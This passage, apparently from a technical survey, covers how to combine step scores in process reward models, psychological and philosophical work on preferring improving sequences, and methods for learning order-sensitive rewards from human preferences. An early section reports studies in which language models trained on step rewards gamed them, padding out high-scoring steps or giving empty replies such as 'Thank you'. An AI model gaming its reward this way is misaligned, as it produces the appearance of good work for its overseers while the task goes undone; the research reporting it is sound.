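The right way to combine step scores depends on what they mean. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends the product or minimum if each score is the probability that the step is correct. Some models instead estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from the current point. If that chance is 0.5 after each of three steps, multiplying gives 0.125, which counts the same doubt three times. The last score works better for such models because it takes the whole solution into account. In practice, the choice can matter little. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), average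 accuracy with the last score and with the product differed by at most one percentage point for all four language models tested.

Some rules use the order of the scores. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which concerns reasoning about images, tries a streak score that adds the length of the current run of correct steps at each correct step and subtracts 1 for each error. Before normalisation, three correct steps followed by an error score 1 + 2 + 3 − 1 = 5, while the same steps with the error second score 1 − 1 + 1 + 2 = 3. Another rule uses the position of the first error. The geometric mean, which ignores order, still did best or nearly best. This is weak evidence against order-sensitive rules, because the candidate solutions differed in content as well as order.

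Symmetric rules can also disagree. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) deleted a step from a solution, added the shortened copy to a pool of 32 candidates and checked whether the selected solution changed. On average, it changed 9.6 percentage points more often under the product than under the geometric mean. The product tends to favour shorter solutions because each step score below 1 lowers it. For example, five steps at 0.9 score 0.59 and four score 0.66, while the geometric mean is 0.9 in both cases. On 500 unedited competition-level problems scored by a Qwen model, the two rules picked different solutions 216 times but got almost the same number of answers right (372 and 369).

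The combining rule matters more in training, where a language model can learn to exploit it. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained models with either the usual sum of step scores or their minimum. Under the minimum, every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score as its credit, and later steps receive 0. So two solutions with the same minimum have the same total score, but the position of the worst step determines which steps training encourages or discourages. (The model doesn't need a separate memory variable here, because its state is the problem plus all the steps so far.)

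When step rewards were summed, the model could increase its total by writing more high-scoring "thinking" steps without solving the problem. Training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30, from 39.5 before training. When the minimum step reward was used instead, the average reached 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 for a model trained only on whether final answers were correct. Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems raised it to 53.3, though nearly all of that increase came from one benchmark, AMC23. On the other four, the three models trained without the sum averaged between 45.3 and 46.

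Using the minimum step score only delayed the exploitation. When Cheng and colleagues relied on step scores alone, the model eventually learned to give empty or irrelevant responses such as "Thank you." The process reward model scored these highly because each step's score depends only on that step and what came before it, so the score can't reflect the absence of a solution afterward.

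## Whether people value order, and whether they should

A score for a whole trajectory can favour an early peak, a small decline or an upward slope, and the designer has to choose which. Psychologists have tested which orders people prefer, mostly with dinners, weekends, pictures and pay. Philosophers have debated whether the order of good and bad periods can make a life better.

### Choosing a sequence in advance

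Discounting favours putting the best events first, but experiments in the early 1990s found that people often prefer them last. In one, Loewenstein and Sicherman asked people to compare five-year salaries with the same total. *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 2008) reports that 83% preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. The falling salary is better for anyone who can save, because they can set the early money aside and spend it later. *Negative Time Preference* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1991) reports that pointing this out to participants made little difference.

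The preference depends on whether people see a sequence. *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1993) asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about free dinners. Most (86%) preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, and 80% of those wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when asked to choose the order of a French and a Greek dinner a month apart, 57% wanted the Greek dinner first. The pattern was the same when dinner at home replaced the Greek dinner. Most people eat at home most evenings anyway, so this version changed little except how the choice was described. A discounted sum cannot fit both answers, because wanting the French dinner sooner requires a discount factor below 1 and wanting it last requires one above 1.

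In another question, 48 museum visitors had to schedule one weekend with an unpleasant aunt and one with friends. When the weekends were consecutive, 90% put the aunt first, compared with 52% when they were 26 weeks apart. When the weekends were consecutive but half a year away, 83% put the aunt first. Loewenstein and Prelec conclude that people prefer a sequence to improve when its events seem to belong together. Frederick and Loewenstein are more cautious about this example, because people may just want to get the aunt's visit over with, as they might even if it were the only event.

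### Improvement and even spread

People also like to spread good events out. When 37 Yale students chose between the first and second of three weekends for a French dinner, with dinner at home on the other two, 84% chose the second. When both options also included a lobster dinner on the third weekend, 54% chose the first. So at least 38% of the students must have changed their answer because of a dinner that both options shared.

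This violates separability, the condition that events common to two sequences should not affect which is better. No sum of per-state rewards can produce the reversal, even with a clock, because the lobster dinner adds the same amount to both options. The multipliers that memorylessness permits don't help, since the third weekend still cancels out. Transition rewards might explain the reversal if people cared about the change from one weekend to the next. To rule this out, Loewenstein and Prelec put extra weekends at home between the dinners, and the reversal remained. Of 51 museum visitors, 88% chose the later French dinner when neither option included the lobster dinner, but 51% chose the earlier one when both did.

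Their model adds two terms to the plain sum of utilities $u_1,\dots,u_n$:

$$V=\sum_{t=1}^{n}u_t+\beta\sum_{t=1}^{n}d_t+\sigma\sum_{t=1}^{n}|d_t|,\qquad d_t=\frac{t}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i-\sum_{i=1}^{t}u_i$$

$d_t$ is what someone would have received by time t under a perfectly even spread, minus what they have actually received. If it is positive, the remaining periods are better on average than those so far. A positive β means the person likes improvement, and a negative σ means they dislike uneven spread.

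For the rising path (4, 1, 5, 9, 6), the values of $d_t$ are 1, 5, 5, 1 and 0. For the falling path (4, 9, 5, 1, 6), they are 1, −3, −3, 1 and 0. The scores are

- rising path: 25 + 12β + 12σ
- falling path: 25 − 4β + 8σ

The falling path is more evenly spread than the rising one. But people who like improvement will still prefer the rising path unless their dislike of uneven spread is more than four times as strong as their liking for improvement.

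With five stages, the improvement term is exactly ten times the fitted slope from the previous section, so a clock in the state is enough to express it. For the spread term, the agent must also keep a running total and know the final total, which it can know in advance only if the set of stages is fixed.

Loewenstein and Prelec estimated β and σ with what amounts to a reordering test. They asked 52 museum visitors to rate, from 1 to 10, all 30 possible orders of five weekends, of which one was very enjoyable, two were moderately enjoyable and two were boring. The estimate of β was positive for 77% of the visitors, and the estimate of σ was negative for 67%. With the moderate weekend valued exactly halfway between the other two kinds, the model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with the ratings. A discounted sum with the same number of free parameters had an average correlation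 of 0.38 if the discount factor could exceed 1, and 0.08 if it could not.

Many of these orders end differently, so people might have cared about the last weekend more than the trend. The published average ratings include twelve pairs that control for this. In each pair, as with the rising and falling paths, the two orders start and end with the same weekends but swap the second and fourth. The order with the better weekend later has the higher rating in ten of the twelve pairs, and its average advantage over all twelve is 0.68 points. About two thirds of that advantage comes from three pairs in which the lower-rated order finishes with two boring weekends in a row. In the other nine pairs, the average advantage is 0.31 points. People therefore still prefer improvement when the endpoints are equal, but only slightly, and much of the original effect looks like a dislike of a dull finish.

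Another 57 visitors rated some of these orders along with orders from a second set, which had two very enjoyable weekends and one boring one. If separability held, replacing a boring weekend with a very enjoyable one in the same position would not change the ranking of the possible orders of the other four weekends. It often did, and in 29 of 36 comparisons the change was in the direction the model predicts. All these choices were hypothetical, and none included an outcome worse than a boring weekend.

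### When the preference disappears

People in these experiments chose between sequences or rated them against one another, which draws attention to whether each sequence gets better or worse. Frederick and Loewenstein tried other tasks and found little sign that people preferred improving sequences.

In one study, 100 people awaiting possible jury duty spread 30 films, 30 massages and 30 severe headaches over eight years. Of the resulting sequences, 47% were roughly flat, and the rest were split almost equally between improving and declining. In a similar study of 90 MIT students, 50% of the sequences were flat, 25% improved and 25% declined.

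With money, the preference reversed. Frederick and Loewenstein told 181 Princeton students that one laboratory would pay $2,000 now and $1,000 in a year for taking part in a study. A second laboratory would pay $1,000 now, and the students had to say what it should pay in a year to make the two offers equally good. Someone who preferred rising payments would name less than $2,000, but only four students did. The average answer was $2,711, so on average the students wanted $711 more in total to accept the rising sequence.

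This result differs from the salary study's because a rising salary makes people think of promotion and growing skill, whereas two payments from a laboratory make them think of interest rates. How the question is asked also affects the answer, even when the events are the same. Frederick and Loewenstein asked 340 people about a French and a Greek dinner. Of those who said which order they preferred, 51% favoured having the better dinner last, compared with 37% of those who said which order they would pay more for. In a follow-up, 140 students answered both questions. Nearly all gave the same answer to both, and about two thirds favoured having the better dinner first.

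They found a similar gap with unpleasant events. Participants considered doing three tasks on consecutive days: receiving an electric shock and giving a blood sample, holding a hand in ice water, and counting words. Of those who chose between orders, 73% wanted the worst task first, but the order made no difference to the payment that other participants said they would require.

None of these methods obviously reveals what people really want. Pricing might make people ignore feelings that matter to them, and choosing might make them overrate a trend. But the difference matters in practice for reward models, because Bradley–Terry training uses choices between pairs of trajectories, and choosing has produced a preference for improvement more often than the other methods have. If a developer instead asked the same people what each trajectory was worth, their labels might show a much weaker order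 effect.

### Living through a sequence and remembering it

People's predictions about a sequence can differ from both their choices and their experience. In a study by Hsee, described by Frederick and Loewenstein, 68% of participants predicted that four dinners of rising value would give a better overall experience than four of falling value worth $10 more in total, but 51% chose the falling sequence. In a study by Novemsky and Ratner, people who ate two jellybeans expected the contrast with the first to affect their enjoyment of the second, but it did not. If people prefer improvement because they expect good events to feel better after bad ones, their preference may rest at least partly on a mistaken forecast.

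According to the peak-end rule, people judge a remembered experience by its most intense moment and its last moment, and largely ignore how long it lasted. *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* (Lim, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) describes the classic example. People prefer holding a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds and then at 15°C for another 30 seconds to the first 60 seconds alone, even though the longer version adds discomfort.

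This result is good evidence against the idea that people add up the pain of each moment, but it doesn't show much about whether order matters to them. The extra 30 seconds are less painful than the first 60, so they lower the average pain as well as the pain at the end, and someone who judged by the average would make the same choice. A test of order would keep all 90 seconds and move the warmer water to the start.

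Lim and colleagues compared averaging with the peak-end rule directly. They had 66 heterosexual men rate pictures of women for attractiveness on two separate days, then showed them sequences of four pictures and asked for their overall satisfaction with each sequence. The table gives the average correlation between each way of combining the individual ratings and the men's ratings of the whole sequence:

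| Score for a sequence of four pictures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average of all four | 0.72 |
| Highest rating | 0.51 |
| Last rating | 0.43 |
| Weighted average with fitted weights for each position | 0.74 |

The average of peak and end did better than either alone but worse than the average of all four pictures. The fitted weights were about 0.23, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.28, so later pictures counted slightly more, but these weights did not improve on equal weights by a statistically significant amount. Averaging also did best with sequences of seven pictures and in a task with up to 100.

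For these men and pictures, an order-blind score was therefore a good first approximation. The result may not extend to sequences with a more meaningful trend, since four unrelated pictures give little sense of things getting better or worse. Earlier studies also had mixed results. Lim and colleagues cite support for the peak-end rule in judgements of material goods and news, but not of meals. They also cite a survey in which the rule did not predict people's ratings of their holidays especially well.

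### What a preference label records

A label on a pair of trajectories could reflect any of these kinds of judgement. Someone who compares two written plans is judging in advance, someone who presses a button whenever a robot does well is reacting during the sequence, and someone who watches two videos and then picks one is relying partly on memory. Modelling the judgement as a sum of per-step rewards assumes in all three cases that the person scored each step separately and added up the scores without error.

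Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, discuss this assumption in an appendix. Their method learns a reward as a tree of yes-or-no tests on the current state and action, and adds up the rewards over the trajectory. They note that people who watch videos may give too much weight to the most intense parts and to later parts, which they remember better (the peak-end effect). In their experiments, they placed the two videos side by side so that neither trajectory came first, and looped them without a time limit to let people review every part. They hoped this would "partially mitigate" the effect.

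Showing the videos side by side removes the order between the two trajectories, but not the order of events within each one. Looping the videos does more to reduce the effect of order within each trajectory. Comparing labels given after a single viewing with labels given after unlimited replays would be useful. If people favour the rising path only after a single viewing, memory is the likely cause. If the preference persists after many replays, it may be a considered judgement or the result of something else that replays can't change.

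One such cause is anticipation. Bewley and Lecue warn that people may judge a trajectory by what they expect to happen next, or by what nearly happened. Frederick and Loewenstein likewise suggest that people may read the sequence 2, 3, 4 as if it continued to 5, even when the experimenter tells them not to. This problem remains even when the paths end at the same value. Someone who extrapolates from the overall slope will expect the rising path to keep rising, but someone who extrapolates from the last step will expect it to fall, because it has just dropped from 9 to 6, and will expect the falling path to rise, because it has just climbed from 1 to 6.

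Some explanations of how people prefer to order events in their own lives don't apply to labels. People may put a good dinner last to enjoy looking forward to it, but a person judging a robot doesn't look forward to the robot's good stages in the same way. Memory and extrapolation can still affect that person's judgement. Both are poor reasons to reward an agent for saving its best performance until late, but a reward model flexible enough to fit order-dependent labels will learn the effect whatever its cause.

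### Whether order can make a life better

J. David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* that preferring improvement need not be a mistake. He compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends with success and a peaceful retirement with one that begins in bliss and ends in misery. Even if every moment in one life has an equally good counterpart in the other, so that the sums are the same, Velleman thinks most people would judge the improving life to be better. He concludes that the value of a life is not in general the sum of the well-being at its moments.

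His two lives differ in how they end, so a reader might prefer the improving life only because misery in old age is a bad ending. The rising and falling paths avoid this problem if we read their five numbers as well-being in successive periods of a life. Both lives then have a modest childhood (4) and a fairly comfortable old age (6). The rising life has a terrible youth and a splendid late career, and the falling life has the reverse. Many people would probably still choose the rising life, but perhaps less confidently, since it now ends with a decline and the falling life ends with a recovery.

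Velleman also argues that if well-being were additive, a bad childhood could permanently limit how good a life could be. If each period can be worth at most 10, then after the first two periods the highest possible lifetime total is 35 on the rising path and 43 on the falling path. He finds it implausible that early life should set such limits. But they are odd only if we already doubt that early suffering counts in full, so the argument may not persuade anyone who accepts addition. It also doesn't support ranking the rising path above the falling one, because both lives end with the same total.

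The philosopher Michael Slote described one politician who gains power late after years of obscurity and another who succeeds young and then loses office for good. He suggested that goods count for more when they come late in life. Velleman disagrees that timing alone matters. He imagines offering a politician ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties, with no other details, and suspects that the politician would be indifferent. The preference for late success appears only once we add that it completes a slow ascent, or that the early success precedes a collapse.

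The trend is only part of the explanation. A politician's years of struggle might end with either an election victory or a lottery win that lets him retire, leaving him equally well off from then on. Velleman thinks the victory contributes more to his life because it rewards the struggle, whereas the lottery win makes the struggle pointless. In another example, ten unhappy years of marriage lead either to divorce and a happy second marriage or to happiness in the same marriage. Well-being is the same at every moment in both versions, but in the second the bad years become the foundation of the good ones.

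Velleman considers the objection that divorce leaves an old desire unfulfilled. He supposes that the person had also wanted all along, just as strongly, to start again with someone else, but never acted on that desire. Each ending then fulfils one old desire and frustrates the other, and he still prefers the one in which the earlier effort pays off.

Dale Dorsey similarly explains the appeal of an upward life by how its events relate to one another. On such a view, an upward trend is often a sign of something valuable, such as effort that leads to success, without being valuable itself. Equal moments and equal endpoints make it easier to separate these ideas:

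| Lives compared | Sum of fixed moments | Trend valued for itself | Relations between events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising and falling, both through unconnected luck | equal | rising | equal |
| Rising because early hardship led to success; falling through luck | equal | rising | rising |
| Both rising; hardship led to success in one, luck brought it in the other | equal | equal | the life with earned success |
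| Rising through luck; falling, but lessons from the hardship led to a comfortable old age | equal | rising | falling |

The marriage example has the same structure as the third row, because both versions have the same well-being at the same times. Any score computed only from the stage values will therefore be the same for both, even if it is sensitive to order. This is true of the fitted slope, the largest fall and Loewenstein and Prelec's model. If Velleman and Dorsey are right, a score has to take into account what the events were and how one led to another. Order still matters, because hardship can lead to success only if it comes first, but coming first doesn't guarantee that it will.

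### Putting the difference into the moments

Atomists hold that the value of a life depends only on the value of its moments. Gil Hersch and Daniel Weltman defend this view. One atomist reply is that the value of each moment can include the apparent effect of order. If success is better when it rewards earlier effort, the moment of success is itself better. The period worth 9 might be worth 10 when the person has earned it, so the totals become 26 and 25, which ranks the lives as Velleman does.

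If this reply is right, the third row of the table describes an impossible case, because the two lives don't have equal moments. Like adding the approval to the deploying agent's state, this makes it possible again to get the value of the whole by adding up the values of its moments.

Whether this is convincing depends on what well-being at a moment can include. Velleman treats it as depending only on that moment, and says the person in the happy second marriage is just as well off from day to day as they would have been in a repaired first marriage. An atomist who thinks only feelings count has to agree, since the days may feel identical, but one who counts achievement can say the days of the repaired marriage are better, even if the person would notice no difference.

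Another question is which moment the extra value belongs to. Velleman thinks that later events can change the meaning of earlier ones but not a person's past well-being. An atomist can avoid changing past well-being by assigning the extra value to the later success. The reward for that success then depends only on what has already happened, so an agent could receive it at the time. If the extra value belonged to the years of hardship, nobody could calculate the reward for those years until much later.

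This atomist reply doesn't support order-blind reward models. A developer who accepts it still has to record whether the success was earned, and needs the same information as one who follows Velleman. The two developers disagree about where the value belongs, but they could assign every trajectory the same total.

### Whether the intuition is reliable

Another atomist reply keeps the values of the moments fixed and questions our judgement that the rising life is better. Perhaps people can't imagine two lives with equal sums. They may assume that success in maturity is more satisfying than happiness in childhood, or that misery is worse in old age. Velleman answers that people wouldn't give such reasons if asked. He thinks they would say that a life that improves is better than one that gets worse, other things being equal.

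That answer is weak, because people often don't know what causes their judgements. The psychological evidence gives more specific reasons for doubt. People may extrapolate trends despite instructions, may expect contrasts that they don't experience, and can lose their preference for improvement when they have to name a price. These findings count most against valuing an upward trend for its own sake, as in the first row of the table, where nothing connects the good and bad periods.

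The experiments on dinners and weekends do little to undermine the intuition about earned success in the third row. Both lives there have the same trend, so extrapolating from it can't explain why one seems better. The intuition is still open to doubt, because readers might imagine other differences, such as the pain of a divorce or regret about wasted years, even though Velleman stipulates that the days are equally good.

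Those experiments also count against explaining the appeal of improvement entirely by relations between events. Most museum visitors preferred improving sequences of weekends, even though a boring weekend does nothing to bring about an enjoyable one. They may value improvement itself, enjoy having something to look forward to, or apply a habit formed in cases where early effort does lead to later success. An experiment could help separate these explanations by asking people to judge someone else's past, keeping the stages and endpoints fixed and varying only whether the early hardship contributed to the later success. If people preferred the rising order just as strongly when the events were unconnected, relations between events could not be the main reason.

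## Learning order-sensitive rewards from preferences

A reward model can learn that people prefer one order of events to another, whatever their reasons, only if it can score the two orders differently. Otherwise, labels about order are wasted, and some of them distort what the model learns about everything else.

### What training does with labels about order

Suppose again that nine in ten labellers choose the rising path over the falling path. Developers usually fit reward models by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. If the model predicts that a labeller chooses the rising path with probability p, its average loss on this pair is

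$$L(p)=-0.9\ln p-0.1\ln(1-p)$$

An undiscounted sum of per-state rewards always predicts 0.5 here, which gives a loss of 0.693. A model that can represent the preference predicts 0.9 and reduces the loss to 0.325. Applying a discount factor of 0.9 to the stage values favours the falling path and raises the loss to 1.46.

This failure is easy to miss in a large dataset. If 5% of the pairs differ only in order, and labellers agree on them this strongly, an order-blind model's average loss is only about 0.018 higher than it could be, and its accuracy is about two percentage points lower.

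Pairs that differ only in order don't change an order-blind model. Training adjusts the reward for a state in proportion to the difference in how often the two trajectories visit it, and for these pairs that difference is always zero. Pairs that also differ in content can do harm. Suppose labellers reject runs in which an agent deploys a change before getting approval, and those runs often include a rollback because the reviewer objects afterwards. The model can't respond to the order, but it can reduce its loss by giving rollbacks a low reward. It would then penalise an agent that sensibly withdraws a faulty change.

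### Learning a memory from scored trajectories

One remedy is to let the model build its own memory as it processes a trajectory. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) tested this using numerical labels for each trajectory's return, which is simpler than learning from comparisons.

They treat each trajectory as a bag. The term comes from multiple instance learning, where each training example is a collection of items and only the collection has a label. Here the items are steps and the label is the return, so the model has to work out what each step contributed. The simplest methods of this kind ignore the order of the items. Early and colleagues keep the order and add a hidden state h:

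$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t)$$

At each step, δ updates the memory, and R then computes a reward from the state, the action and the updated memory. A reward machine works the same way, but its memory has finitely many states and a designer usually writes its rules. Here the memory is a list of real numbers, and training fits both δ and R so that the predicted returns match the labels.

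The memory is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sequence one step at a time and learns what to keep. Early and colleagues compared three versions:

- The final-memory version predicts the return from the memory at the end. The reward for a step is the change in the predicted return when the network reads that step.
- The step-reward version computes a reward from the memory at every step and adds up the rewards.
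- The direct-access version also feeds the current state and action straight into the reward calculation, so the memory only has to store the past.

In four of the five tasks, an agent moves around a square for up to 100 steps and can earn rewards in a treasure zone, but the state records only its position. In the Key task, each step in the treasure zone earns a point only if the agent has already visited a key zone. In the Charger task, the reward grows with the time the agent has already spent charging. In the other two, the treasure either switches from harmful to valuable after 50 steps or slides from side to side, so adding a clock to the state would be enough to determine the reward. The fifth task modifies a standard moon-landing game so that the craft must spend 50 steps on the pad and then take off and hover.

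The table gives mean squared errors for the Key task:

| Model | Error in returns | Error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Per-state rewards | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM, final memory | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM, step rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| LSTM, direct access | 0.391 | 0.001 |

All three LSTMs reduced the error in returns by more than 90%, but the one with the most accurate returns had step rewards almost as inaccurate as the per-state model's. A model can therefore score whole trajectories well and still be poorly suited to training an agent that learns from step rewards.

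Early and colleagues plotted the direct-access version's memory in the Key task and found that steps with and without the key formed separate groups. The network had learned roughly the two-state machine that a designer would have written.

They gave agents the learned rewards and included this memory in the state. Agents with the true rewards but no memory did poorly, for the same reason the deploying agent did poorly when it saw only "idle". In the landing task, only agents trained with the direct-access version reliably learned to hover. These agents even outperformed agents that had the true rewards and the true hidden state, possibly because the learned memory was easier to use.

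These results show that a network can learn order-dependent rewards from labels on whole trajectories, but the conditions were favourable. A program computed the labels from a known rule, and an exact return provides much more information than a choice between two clips. Early and colleagues also knew that two numbers could store the relevant history, and sized the network's memory to match.

Early and colleagues tested robustness on the four simpler tasks by swapping labels between trajectories. On all but one measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the direct-access version did as badly as the per-state model with clean labels. Human errors, such as overrating trajectories that end well, are less random than swapped labels. They think a reward model should include such biases, but leave open whether an agent should act on them.

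### The Preference Transformer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, learned history-dependent rewards from comparisons made by people. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, uses a mechanism called attention to let each position in a sequence draw directly on others. Their model gives a clip of H steps the score

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}w_t\,\hat r_t$$

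The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on the clip up to step t, while the importance weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. The weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average, which replaces the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry model.

Both parts can make the score order-sensitive. Suppose the rewards equal the stage values and the weights depend only on position. If the fourth stage's weight is 0.275 higher than the second's, the rising path scores 0.275 × (9 − 1) = 2.2 higher, and the model predicts that 90% of people choose it.

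This would fit the labels but would not help an agent. After training the reward model, Kim and colleagues give the agent only the rewards $\hat r_t$, without the weights, so in this example the agent would again get 25 undiscounted points for either path. Order effects can influence the agent's behaviour only if the model stores them in the rewards, and nothing in the training loss favours that. In the main experiments, the agent's policy also used only the current state, which did not always identify the history being rewarded. Kim and colleagues mention using the weights in reinforcement learning as future work.

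They labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips per dataset themselves, then trained simulated robots on recorded behaviour. The table gives average scores over eight runs, with the LSTM model of Early and colleagues adapted to comparisons:

| Task | True task reward | Per-state | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.3 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
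| Manipulating objects | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The gain is large in mazes, but in hopping and walking, one of the four datasets accounts for about 86% of the lead over per-state rewards. The LSTM's rewards also depend on history, yet they did worse than per-state rewards at manipulating objects, so access to history can't fully explain the gains.

Kim and colleagues also replaced the human labels with labels from a program that compares undiscounted sums of task rewards. The Preference Transformer still did well, although a sum of rewards can express everything in these labels. Kim and colleagues suggest that using the history produces rewards that are easier to learn from. This may be right, but the result means that high scores on these tasks don't show that people's labels depended on order.

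Their backflip experiment is more relevant. With 300 comparisons, they taught a one-legged robot to turn over twice in each jump, which an agent with per-state rewards failed to learn. A double backflip followed by a plain jump has the same two take-offs, two rotations and two landings as two single backflips, but in a different order. A reward for double backflips has to depend on how many rotations have happened since the last take-off, which the robot's current position and speed don't reveal.

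### Later comparisons

Later results have been mixed. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that agents trained with Preference Transformer rewards did worse on hopping, walking and running tasks than agents trained with per-state rewards, and that their training fluctuated more. In one 712-step hopping episode, the per-state rewards tracked the robot's jumps, landings and final fall, whereas the Preference Transformer's rewards barely responded to them and repeated every 200 steps for the first 600.

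Tu and colleagues had trained the model on clips of 200 steps, and think it cannot handle longer sequences. Cutting an episode into blocks of 200 steps avoids that problem, but the history restarts with every block. Kim and colleagues describe giving the model the most recent H steps before each reward instead. The poor result may therefore partly reflect how Tu and colleagues computed the rewards. Both procedures limit the model's memory to the length of the labelled clips. With 200-step clips, the model could not connect an approval to a deployment 300 steps later under either procedure.

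*Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform and benchmark for learning from human feedback, has mixed results on whether transformer reward models outperform per-state networks. With crowdsourced labels and the same learning algorithm, the transformer scored 53.0 on one hopping dataset and the per-state network scored 1.8. On the corresponding walking dataset, the transformer scored 1.8 and the per-state network scored 20.6, with a standard deviation of 36.3.

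Such scores also depend on details unrelated to order. If two clips have the same length, adding a constant to every per-state reward changes both sums equally, so comparing the clips cannot determine that constant. But in tasks where a fall ends the episode, a positive constant encourages the robot to stay upright, and a negative one encourages it to fall early. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which reimplemented both types of reward model, set negative rewards to zero in the hopping and walking tasks and left them unchanged in tasks that don't end early.

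*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) derives rewards from the agent's own value estimates instead of training a separate reward model. These estimates don't use history, but Hejna and Sadigh reported results competitive with transformer-based and other history-dependent rewards, with fewer parameters. These benchmarks are therefore weak tests of order sensitivity. The robots' states usually include positions and speeds, which may be enough information for most of the tasks.

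Even so, *PrefMoE* (2026) describes a shift towards sequence models, on the grounds that human preferences often depend on context over time. It also notes that these models usually assume all labels come from one consistent source. A nine-to-one split might mean that each labeller chooses the rising path 90% of the time, or that 90% of labellers always choose it and the rest never do. A score difference of 2.2 fits both cases, so a developer who sees only the fitted model can't tell whether labellers share a weak preference or firmly disagree.

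### Judging decisions instead of rewards

People may also judge a clip by how good its decisions were. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed this in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022), using the idea of regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. For a clip that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_H$, in an environment without randomness or discounting, the regret is

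$$V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}r_t+V^*(s_H)\Big)$$

where $V^*$ is the highest total reward that an agent can still earn from a given state. Suppose a robot is 10 steps from its goal and loses 1 point per step until it gets there. One clip shows it taking three steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking three steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so a sum of rewards predicts that people choose each one half the time. The best possible total is −10 from the start, −7 after approaching and −13 after moving away. The regrets are therefore 0 and 6, and a Bradley–Terry model based on regret predicts that almost everyone chooses the approaching robot.

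If rewards depend only on the current state, the order of the middle stages still does not affect regret. The rising and falling paths have the same total reward, first state and last state, so they have the same regret. Moving a stage to the end of a clip can change the regret, but only because the clip then ends in a different state.

Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than the sum of rewards did. A poor fit to a sum of rewards is therefore not enough to show that labellers care about order, because they may be judging by regret instead.

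Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues later tested three ways to bring people's choices closer to a preference model in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025): showing people the quantities the model uses, training them to follow it, and rewording the question. All three worked. A developer could presumably teach labellers to ignore order in the same way. That would be reasonable if the order effects came from imperfect memory, but a mistake if labellers were objecting to a late approval.

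### Comparing clips from the same stage

In a task with several stages, a reward model learns very little from some comparisons. *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to reach an object, grasp it and carry it back. A labeller who sees one clip of the robot travelling and another of it grasping has to compare two different activities. When people compared 20-step clips from successful runs of a window-opening task, they tended to prefer the clip from later in the run. From such labels, a reward model can learn that pulling the handle is closer to success than reaching for it, but little about how to do either well.

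STAIR therefore looks for pairs of clips from the same stage, without requiring anyone to define the stages. It learns a temporal distance between states:

$$d(x,y)=\ln\frac{p(y\mid y)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

Here p(y | x) is the discounted probability that the agent, following its current policy, is in state y after starting from x. If this probability is ten times as high when the agent starts from y, the distance is ln 10, or about 2.3. STAIR averages four distances between two clips: start to start, end to end, and each clip's start to the other's end. It then favours pairs that have a small average distance and on which several copies of the reward model disagree.

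In a door-opening task with 500 comparisons, the robot succeeded 52% of the time with STAIR and 20% with PEBBLE, an earlier method that selected pairs by disagreement alone. The standard deviations were large, at 23 percentage points for STAIR and 18 for PEBBLE. With 5,000 comparisons, the robot succeeded 100% of the time with STAIR and 86% with PEBBLE. A program labeled the pairs by comparing total task rewards. In a separate study, people judged STAIR's pairs to be from the same stage more often than PEBBLE's.

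STAIR uses the stages of a task to choose comparisons, but its reward model is still a sum of per-state rewards, so without discounting it is blind to order. Its labels also contain little information about how stages should be ordered, because its selection favors clips that stay within one stage. This does no harm in a window-opening task, since the robot can't pull the handle before reaching it. But the deploying agent can deploy before or after getting approval, and comparing short clips of approvals with one another would never show that approval has to come first.

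### Preferences from an automaton

When the required order is known, a program can provide the labels. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, describe the order of a task's subgoals with a finite automaton and use it to rank trajectories. Their basic score is

$$\text{score}(\tau)=w_s N_s(\tau)-w_d\,d(\tau)$$

$N_s$ is the number of subgoals completed in the correct order, and $d$ is the distance from the agent's last position to the next subgoal. The weight $w_s$ is much larger than $w_d$, so distance matters mainly between trajectories that have completed the same number of subgoals. The deploying agent completes two subgoals on Monday but only one on Tuesday, because the early deployment doesn't count, so Monday's run ranks higher.

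The score serves only to decide which trajectory is better. A separate reward model then learns from these rankings with the loss

$$\max\big(0,\;m-(\hat R(\tau_p)-\hat R(\tau_n))\big)$$

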